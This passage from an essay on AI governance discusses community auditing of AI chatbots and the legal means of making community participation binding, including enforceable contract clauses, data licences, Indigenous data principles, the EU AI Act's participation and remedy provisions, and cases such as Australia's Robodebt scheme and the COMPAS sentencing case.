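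Auditing also takes time and skill. Eticas, an algorithmic auditing organisation, objects that user-led audits shift the burden onto individuals who may lack the technical knowledge to investigate a problem and build a case. Zhao and colleagues describe understaffed classrooms and overwhelming workloads in Hawai'i, so teachers there might have the knowledge but not the time. The 26 students who tested MonitrLLM were entered in a raffle for six $50 gift cards, which comes to about $1.46 per report, and at least 20 of them would have received nothing. This may be acceptable for a two-week trial, but auditors who provide continuing oversight should receive proper wages, paid by the hour so that they have no reason to exaggerate what they find.

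Lam told Stanford HAI in an interview that IndieLabel aimed to help non-technical people "convince developers the problem deserves their attention". If that is all an audit can do, the community has to persuade a company to fix its own product. Paying community members and requiring the company to respond would share that burden more fairly.

Some of the evidence will be confidential. If only the specialists see the raw transcripts, they might accidentally cut the detail that explains a fault when they edit extracts for the community auditors. Where that seems likely, the office could ask the person concerned for permission to show the community auditors the original.

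Communities also have secrets to protect. Zhao and colleagues discuss the fear that companies will take Indigenous cultural material to train AI without giving anything back. A thorough report on a model's errors about Hawaiian stories would also give the company free corrections. The teachers might want the company to make those corrections, but they should be able to set terms for any other use before they hand over the report.

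Some audits are distressing. Park and colleagues note that auditors may have to read harmful material and sometimes invent it. Participants in the Queer in AI workshop who discussed data labelling pointed out that queer workers routinely face concentrated hatred of people like themselves in this work. The experience that makes community auditors good at recognising abuse can also make it more painful for them to read. Specialists or AI agents could write most of the attacks, and community auditors could judge a limited sample, with counselling available and the right to stop without losing pay. This would spare community auditors some of the harm, but the audit might miss attacks that only they would have thought of.

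The remaining worry is that community involvement will make audits less rigorous. Managers could dismiss a report that drew large conclusions from a few complaints. Auditors can guard against this by having two people assess each conversation separately before comparing notes, as the MonitrLLM researchers did. Managers could also use a cheap community workshop as an excuse to cancel an expensive technical audit. The rules for the audit can prevent this by requiring evidence from both.

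Specialists and community auditors may disagree about the same results. A statistician might consider a 2 per cent error rate good for software of this kind, while claimants find it intolerable because some errors could lead to evictions. The audit report should give the error rate and both judgements, so that the steering body can decide which judgement should determine whether the chatbot stays in use.

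## Contracts, laws and remedies that make participation binding

A steering body can vote to switch off a benefits chatbot, but if its powers come only from an office policy, managers can rewrite the policy and leave the chatbot running. The members need an enforceable right, which has five parts: a holder, who can insist on it; a duty-bearer, who must comply; a trigger, the event that brings the duty into effect; a forum, such as a court or an arbitrator, that can decide whether the duty-bearer complied; and a remedy that the forum can order for a breach.

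### Rewriting "the community shall be consulted"

Policies on AI often include wording like "the community shall be consulted". This doesn't identify anyone who could complain, because "the community" has no list of members and no representative. It also sets no deadline, so managers could comply by holding a single meeting, even a year after the launch. Nor does it specify who must do the consulting, who would settle a dispute, or what would follow if nobody were consulted.

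A version with all five parts might read:

> The benefits office must not launch the chatbot in a new language, or replace the model behind it, until the steering body has approved the change in writing. The office must give the steering body the error rate for each language at least 30 days before the vote. If the office breaks this rule, the steering body or any affected claimant may apply to an independent adjudicator, who must decide within 14 days. The adjudicator may order the office to suspend the chatbot in that language, reopen affected claims and repay what claimants lost. The office must pay the applicant's reasonable costs unless the applicant acted in bad faith.

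Both the steering body and claimants hold rights under the clause, so managers who win over the steering body cannot stop a claimant from bringing a case. The trigger is the clause's weakest part because managers could, without a vote, keep the same model but rewrite its instructions so that it asked about immigration status at the start of every conversation. Adding "or fail any test the steering body has set" would cover most such changes.

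A right can have all five parts and still give its holder little power. French employers must consult their works council, an elected body that represents employees, before introducing new technology. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend several AI tools until it had finished consulting. The company had described the tools as a pilot, but employees were already using them. The works council could therefore enforce its right to be consulted, but the company could still reject the council's opinion.

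### Six legal routes

| Route | Who can enforce it | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| Public procurement terms | The public buyer, and affected people if the contract or the law allows it | The supplier |
| Community benefits agreement | The organisations that signed it | The company building the project |
| Community data licence | Whoever owns the copyright | Anyone who uses the data in a way that needs permission |
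| Collective agreement or works council right | The union or works council | The employer |
| Indigenous consent and data principles | The people concerned, where a treaty, law or agreement recognises the right | Usually the state, or whoever signed the agreement |
| Regulation | The regulator, and affected people if the law lets them sue | The companies and public bodies it covers |

Procurement is probably the quickest of these routes, because it needs no new law. Amsterdam's standard terms oblige suppliers of algorithms to explain how their systems work and let the city audit them. The European Union based its model clauses for buying AI on these terms. But if a supplier refused an audit and the city let the matter drop, a benefit claimant usually could not enforce the terms instead. Contracts traditionally give rights only to the people who sign them. Many countries make an exception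 for outsiders whom a contract is meant to benefit, but courts can be reluctant to apply it to government contracts. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held that a county running health clinics could not sue drug companies for overcharging the clinics, even though the companies had agreed with the federal government to limit their prices. The court reasoned partly that Congress had left enforcement to a federal department. A contract for the chatbot should therefore name the steering body and state that it can enforce particular clauses.

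In a community benefits agreement, local groups support a building project, or stop opposing it, in return for specific promises. In 2001, a Los Angeles coalition signed one with the company developing the area around the Staples Center arena. The company promised affordable homes, a target for jobs that paid a living wage, and at least $1 million for parks. The groups signed the agreement themselves, so they did not depend on the city to enforce it. A similar 2005 agreement for the Atlantic Yards project in Brooklyn called for an independent monitor, but the company never hired one. Groups that had not signed could do little about it, and some signatories received money from the company.

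These agreements work best when a company needs planning permission. Communities therefore have more leverage over AI companies when they build data centres than when they release models. A town might win limits on noise and water use, but it has little say in how a chatbot answers questions.

Workers generally have stronger rights than other affected communities. In Germany, an employer needs its works council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If they cannot agree, a conciliation committee with an impartial chair decides. The employer pays the works council's necessary costs, including an expert's fees when the council has to assess AI. This comes close to a steering body with a veto, its own analyst and a forum for disputes, but the veto covers only certain subjects. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop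 a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the company could not see what they typed and so could not monitor them.

The Writers Guild of America won its rights over AI through a 148-day strike. Under its 2023 contract, Hollywood studios cannot require writers to use AI, and must tell writers if any material they are given was generated by AI. The union can take a studio to arbitration over a breach. The benefits office's caseworkers could negotiate a right to override the chatbot in the same way, but claimants lack that leverage because they have no work to withhold.

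### Data licences and Indigenous rights

A data licence lets a community set terms before anyone trains a model on its material. Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of Care*, worked with three disability organisations, including one in Kenya for people with visual impairments and another for people with dwarfism. Each was assembling 400 photographs of its members as they wanted image generators to portray them. After a 90-minute class on copyright, the organisations' project leads used a worksheet to adapt a standard licence from Creative Commons, a non-profit that publishes free licences. All three chose a version that requires users to give credit and to share any adapted work on the same terms, over one that gives up all control.

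They then added their own restrictions. The dwarfism organisation banned pharmaceutical uses because it had long refused requests to use its material in marketing treatments for dwarfism. It also banned entertainment uses such as wrestling and circus acts. Another organisation banned facial recognition and any attempt to identify the people in the pictures.

Some of these additions may be hard to enforce because they conflict with the standard licence, which allows commercial use and adaptation. The Kenyan organisation prohibited modification, and the dwarfism organisation prohibited use by for-profit companies. A company could argue that the standard text permitted what the additions forbade, so each organisation would be safer with a single consistent licence. The Kenyan project lead asked whether the terms were "just suggestions" and who would have to look for breaches, the organisation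 or the website hosting the photographs. Choksi and colleagues accept that a licence does not provide the monitoring or money needed to enforce it.

Courts enforce free licences when an owner discovers a breach and sues. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that a programmer who gave away model-railway software could use copyright law against a company that had copied it without the required credits. But the copyright in a photograph usually belongs to the photographer, so the person in the picture may have no right to enforce the licence. A developer may not need a licence in countries whose copyright exceptions cover AI training.

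Indigenous peoples have claimed authority over both land and data. Under the principle of free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), which appears in the United Nations' 2007 declaration on their rights, a government should seek a people's agreement before approving a project that affects them. The declaration is not a treaty, so the principle becomes binding mainly through other laws and the courts. Suriname had allowed logging and mining on the Saramaka people's land without their agreement. In 2007 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that the state needed their consent for large projects with a major impact on their territory, and ordered it to recognise their land and pay into a development fund. Suriname was slow to carry out the orders on land, and the court was still supervising the case years later.

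Two sets of principles apply this idea to data. First Nations in Canada developed OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. Under an agreement with the Chiefs of Ontario, the research institute ICES needs First Nations' approval to use health data that identifies their members as First Nations people. The second set, CARE, stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. *Stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system’s entire lifecycle* recommends CARE as a framework and describes an early project with Kalinga State University in the Philippines, in which communities are meant to control how others digitise and use their traditional knowledge.

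Neither set of principles provides a court or a penalty, so communities have to write them into agreements or rely on ordinary law. Members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood to university scientists for diabetes research, and later learned that it had also been used to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. They sued, and in 2010, after years of litigation over consent and other issues, the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the samples. An agreement based on OCAP could have let the tribe refuse the extra studies before they began.

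### Participation under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires many precautions for high-risk systems but very little participation by the people they affect. The European Commission's *Article 27* sets out the requirement that comes closest to participation, the fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must complete one before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI. Companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must also complete one.

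A hospital assessing its triage chatbot would have to describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect and how it could harm them. It would also have to describe how people will oversee the chatbot and what the hospital will do if something goes wrong, including how patients can complain. It would then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces most of the Act. The hospital could rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one by the system's provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

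The hospital could complete the assessment without speaking to a patient. Kaminski and Malgieri (2025) point out in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* that an explanatory passage of the Act suggests deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups but does not oblige them to. The claim in the commentary on lifecycle involvement that the Act requires stakeholder involvement is therefore wrong, at least for these assessments.

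| Part of the Act | What affected people get | Required or encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Article 26 | Notice to workers and their representatives before an employer uses high-risk AI | Notice is required; consultation depends on other laws |
| Article 27 | A possible role in the impact assessment | Encouraged |
| Article 67 | A possible seat on a forum that advises the European Commission | The forum is required, but not a seat for affected people |
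| Article 85 | A right to complain to the national authority | The authority must take complaints into account |
| Article 86 | An explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI | Required on request |
| Article 95 | A possible role in design under voluntary codes | Encouraged |

The advisory forum is only required to meet twice a year and gives opinions when the Commission or the board of national representatives asks for them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission chooses most of the forum's members for their expertise in AI, which may exclude people whose knowledge comes from living with a system's mistakes.

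The right to complain is broader. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains that individuals and organisations can both complain without showing that the system harmed them. A Somali community centre could therefore report a faulty benefits system on behalf of claimants who were afraid to come forward. However, the version of the Act in force since July 2026, as given in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, only requires the authority to take complaints into account and sets no deadline for a decision. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, a person can go to court if the regulator has not reported on a complaint within three months.

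Under Article 86, a claimant could ask the benefits office to explain the main elements of a decision and AI's role in it. Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* shows that this right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. But if the chatbot wrongly advised someone not to apply, the office would have no decision to explain. A chatbot that only gives advice might not count as high-risk, since the Act's list covers systems that assess whether people qualify for benefits.

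If a high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority must order the company responsible to deal with the risk, even if the system follows every rule, as Springlex's *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk* sets out. This is one of the Act's more useful powers for communities, though less well known, because a community that brought evidence of harm would not also have to find a breach of the Act.

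These protections will arrive later than legislators first planned. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect in July 2026. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), it moved the main duties for listed uses such as benefits and employment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as some medical devices, is 2 August 2028. Article 27 is among the postponed duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Commission had proposed linking the start date to the availability of technical standards, but legislators chose fixed dates. With fixed dates, affected people know when they can begin to rely on the rules.

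The right to complain has applied since August 2026, but some countries may have no body to receive complaints. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) noted shortly before the deadline that most member states were not on track to set up their authorities in time. The right to an explanation under Article 86 is less certain. It was also due to apply from August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems do not apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that it has no duty to explain anything before then.

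European data protection law requires slightly more participation. An organisation that has to assess a risky use of personal data must, where appropriate, seek the views of the people concerned. Kaminski and Malgieri criticise official guidelines that accept a simple survey for this purpose. They reviewed a range of European and American laws and knew of none that obliged companies or agencies to adopt what affected people recommended.

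To strengthen these laws, they suggest that legislators could give affected groups a veto, or require companies to report when they overrule an objection. They also suggest that regulators could set a threshold of objections that would trigger an investigation or even a recall, which would help people who have no steering body. If 50 claimants objected to the benefits chatbot, for example, the regulator might have to review it within 60 days. A supplier's competitor could organise objections, so the regulator would need to check that they came from real claimants. An unnecessary review would still do less damage than an unnecessary ban.

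Kaminski and Malgieri also worry that objections may never reach a regulator. Under the AI Act, a company that follows official technical standards will be presumed to comply with the law. If those standards treat consultation as optional, a company could hear a serious objection during a private assessment, ignore it and still meet the standard. Sending unresolved objections to the regulator with the impact assessment would prevent this.

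### From an incident to a remedy

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authority, normally within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten days if someone has died. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider and the authority. Patients and claimants cannot start this process themselves, although they can complain separately. The Commission's guidance on these reports was still unfinished in mid-2026, according to FPF.

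The benefits office's contract or rules could give claimants a more direct route.

| Step | Who may start it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Any claimant, adviser, caseworker or auditor | The office replies within two working days |
| Suspension | The steering body, or the caseworker on duty if someone may lose their home | 24 hours, for the affected language or task |
| Repair | The office, with the developer if the fault is in the model | 30 days, followed by a retest by independent auditors |
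| Compensation | A claimant, or the steering body on behalf of a group | A decision within 60 days and payment 14 days later |

Suspension should come before the office has established the cause, because claimants may keep losing money during a long investigation. The office can limit the harm from a false alarm by switching off only the Somali version and offering interpreters instead. Someone independent of both the office and the steering body should hear any appeal against the suspension.

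Remedies have to include people who never complained. If the chatbot gave wrong advice in 18 per cent of 400 Somali conversations, each with a different person, it misled about 72 people. If only 12 complained, compensating only those who complained would reach at most one in six. The office should search its records for similar conversations, contact the people involved and reopen their claims.

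The office could pay a lost benefit with interest, and any late fees the claimant owed her landlord. But money may not be enough for a family that has already lost its home, which is a strong argument for stopping the chatbot early.

Existing law leaves gaps in compensation. Fines under the AI Act go to public authorities, not to the people harmed. A new EU product liability directive covers AI software sold after 9 December 2026 and makes it easier for people to claim for injury, damaged property or lost data, but it does not cover purely financial losses, such as a missed housing payment. The AI Act relies on other EU and national laws to fill such gaps, and the European Commission's *Recital 170* states that these laws already provide effective remedies.

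Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long a remedy can take even when the fault is simple. From 2016 the government used an automated system to find people it believed it had overpaid. The system spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported, using no machine learning. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they correctly claimed benefits. The government then told people to prove that they did not owe the money.

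In 2017 tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaging could not establish a debt. An appeal would have risked a binding ruling, but the department did not appeal and kept using the method on other people. The scheme began to collapse only in 2019, when a public legal aid service helped bring a test case and the government conceded that the debt was unlawful. In 2020 the government settled a class action by agreeing to pay A$112 million in compensation, refund more than A$700 million and cancel other debts. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

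People who won their individual cases therefore could not stop the system from harming others. Kaminski and Malgieri propose a group right to contest AI systems, which could lead to a new assessment or a recall. Under such a rule, a few successful appeals against the same fault could have forced the Australian department to suspend averaging in 2017.

A Wisconsin judge who sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison had seen a report from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates a person's risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not properly challenge his score because the company kept its formula secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court upheld his sentence, reasoning that he could check the information about himself and that the judge had not relied on the score alone. The court required future reports to warn judges about the software's limitations, which may have helped later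 defendants but gave Loomis no remedy. A right to have an independent expert examine the software in confidence would have given him a better chance to show whether the score was wrong.

### Limits of legal enforcement

A contract between the benefits office and its supplier does not bind the company that developed the underlying model. If an update performs worse in Somali, the steering body cannot sue the developer for breach of contract. The office can still agree to pause the chatbot whenever a new model fails the Somali test. It can also require its supplier to obtain advance notice of updates and access to older versions, and to pass those rights on. Large developers may refuse to change their terms for one city, but a group of cities would be harder to refuse.

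Many communities also lack legal personality, the status needed to sign contracts or sue. The Saramaka faced this problem, and the Inter-American Court ordered Suriname to recognise them as a collective. A city could instead set up its steering body as a public body with power to sue, or claimants could register a non-profit. European data protection law already allows some non-profits to bring complaints for individuals and sometimes claim compensation for them. Oakland's surveillance ordinance avoided the problem by letting anyone sue over a violation.

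Lack of money is at least as serious a barrier. Suppose the chatbot cost 200 claimants £150 each and a court case would cost £20,000. No individual would sue over £150. Even if all 200 sued together and had a 60 per cent chance of winning, they would recover £18,000 on average, less than the case would cost. If the office had to pay their costs whenever it lost, their expected costs would fall to £8,000 and the case would be worth bringing. A free adjudicator would help more, because claimants would not risk owing £20,000 if they lost. Kaminski and Malgieri found no law that specifically paid for training or other support to help affected groups participate.

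Rights also differ from place to place. A French works council can have AI tools suspended until the company has consulted it, while employees of the same company elsewhere may have no such body. The Kenyan disability organisation wanted its licence to comply with Kenya's data protection law, but a company that misused its photographs might be in California. Contracts can reduce this problem by naming the governing law and sending disputes to arbitration, since most countries enforce foreign arbitration awards. These terms would not help against someone who copied the photographs without agreeing to the contract. Arbitration is also often private, so the contract should require the arbitrator to publish the decision.

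The remaining objection is that companies will withdraw if communities demand too much, and some do. After Canada passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay news publishers, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there, while Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. The companies responded in opposite ways because they valued news differently. A developer that regards one city as a minor customer may behave like Meta. Image-generator companies could likewise ignore the disability organisations' 400 photographs and continue to portray the organisations' members badly.

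A community should therefore work out what it would lose if the service ended before it sets its terms. The benefits office can reduce the damage by keeping enough caseworkers to handle claims, storing its records in a form another supplier can use, and requiring six months' notice before the service ends. If it has dismissed its interpreters, Somali speakers may have to accept a poor chatbot because they would otherwise have no help at all.
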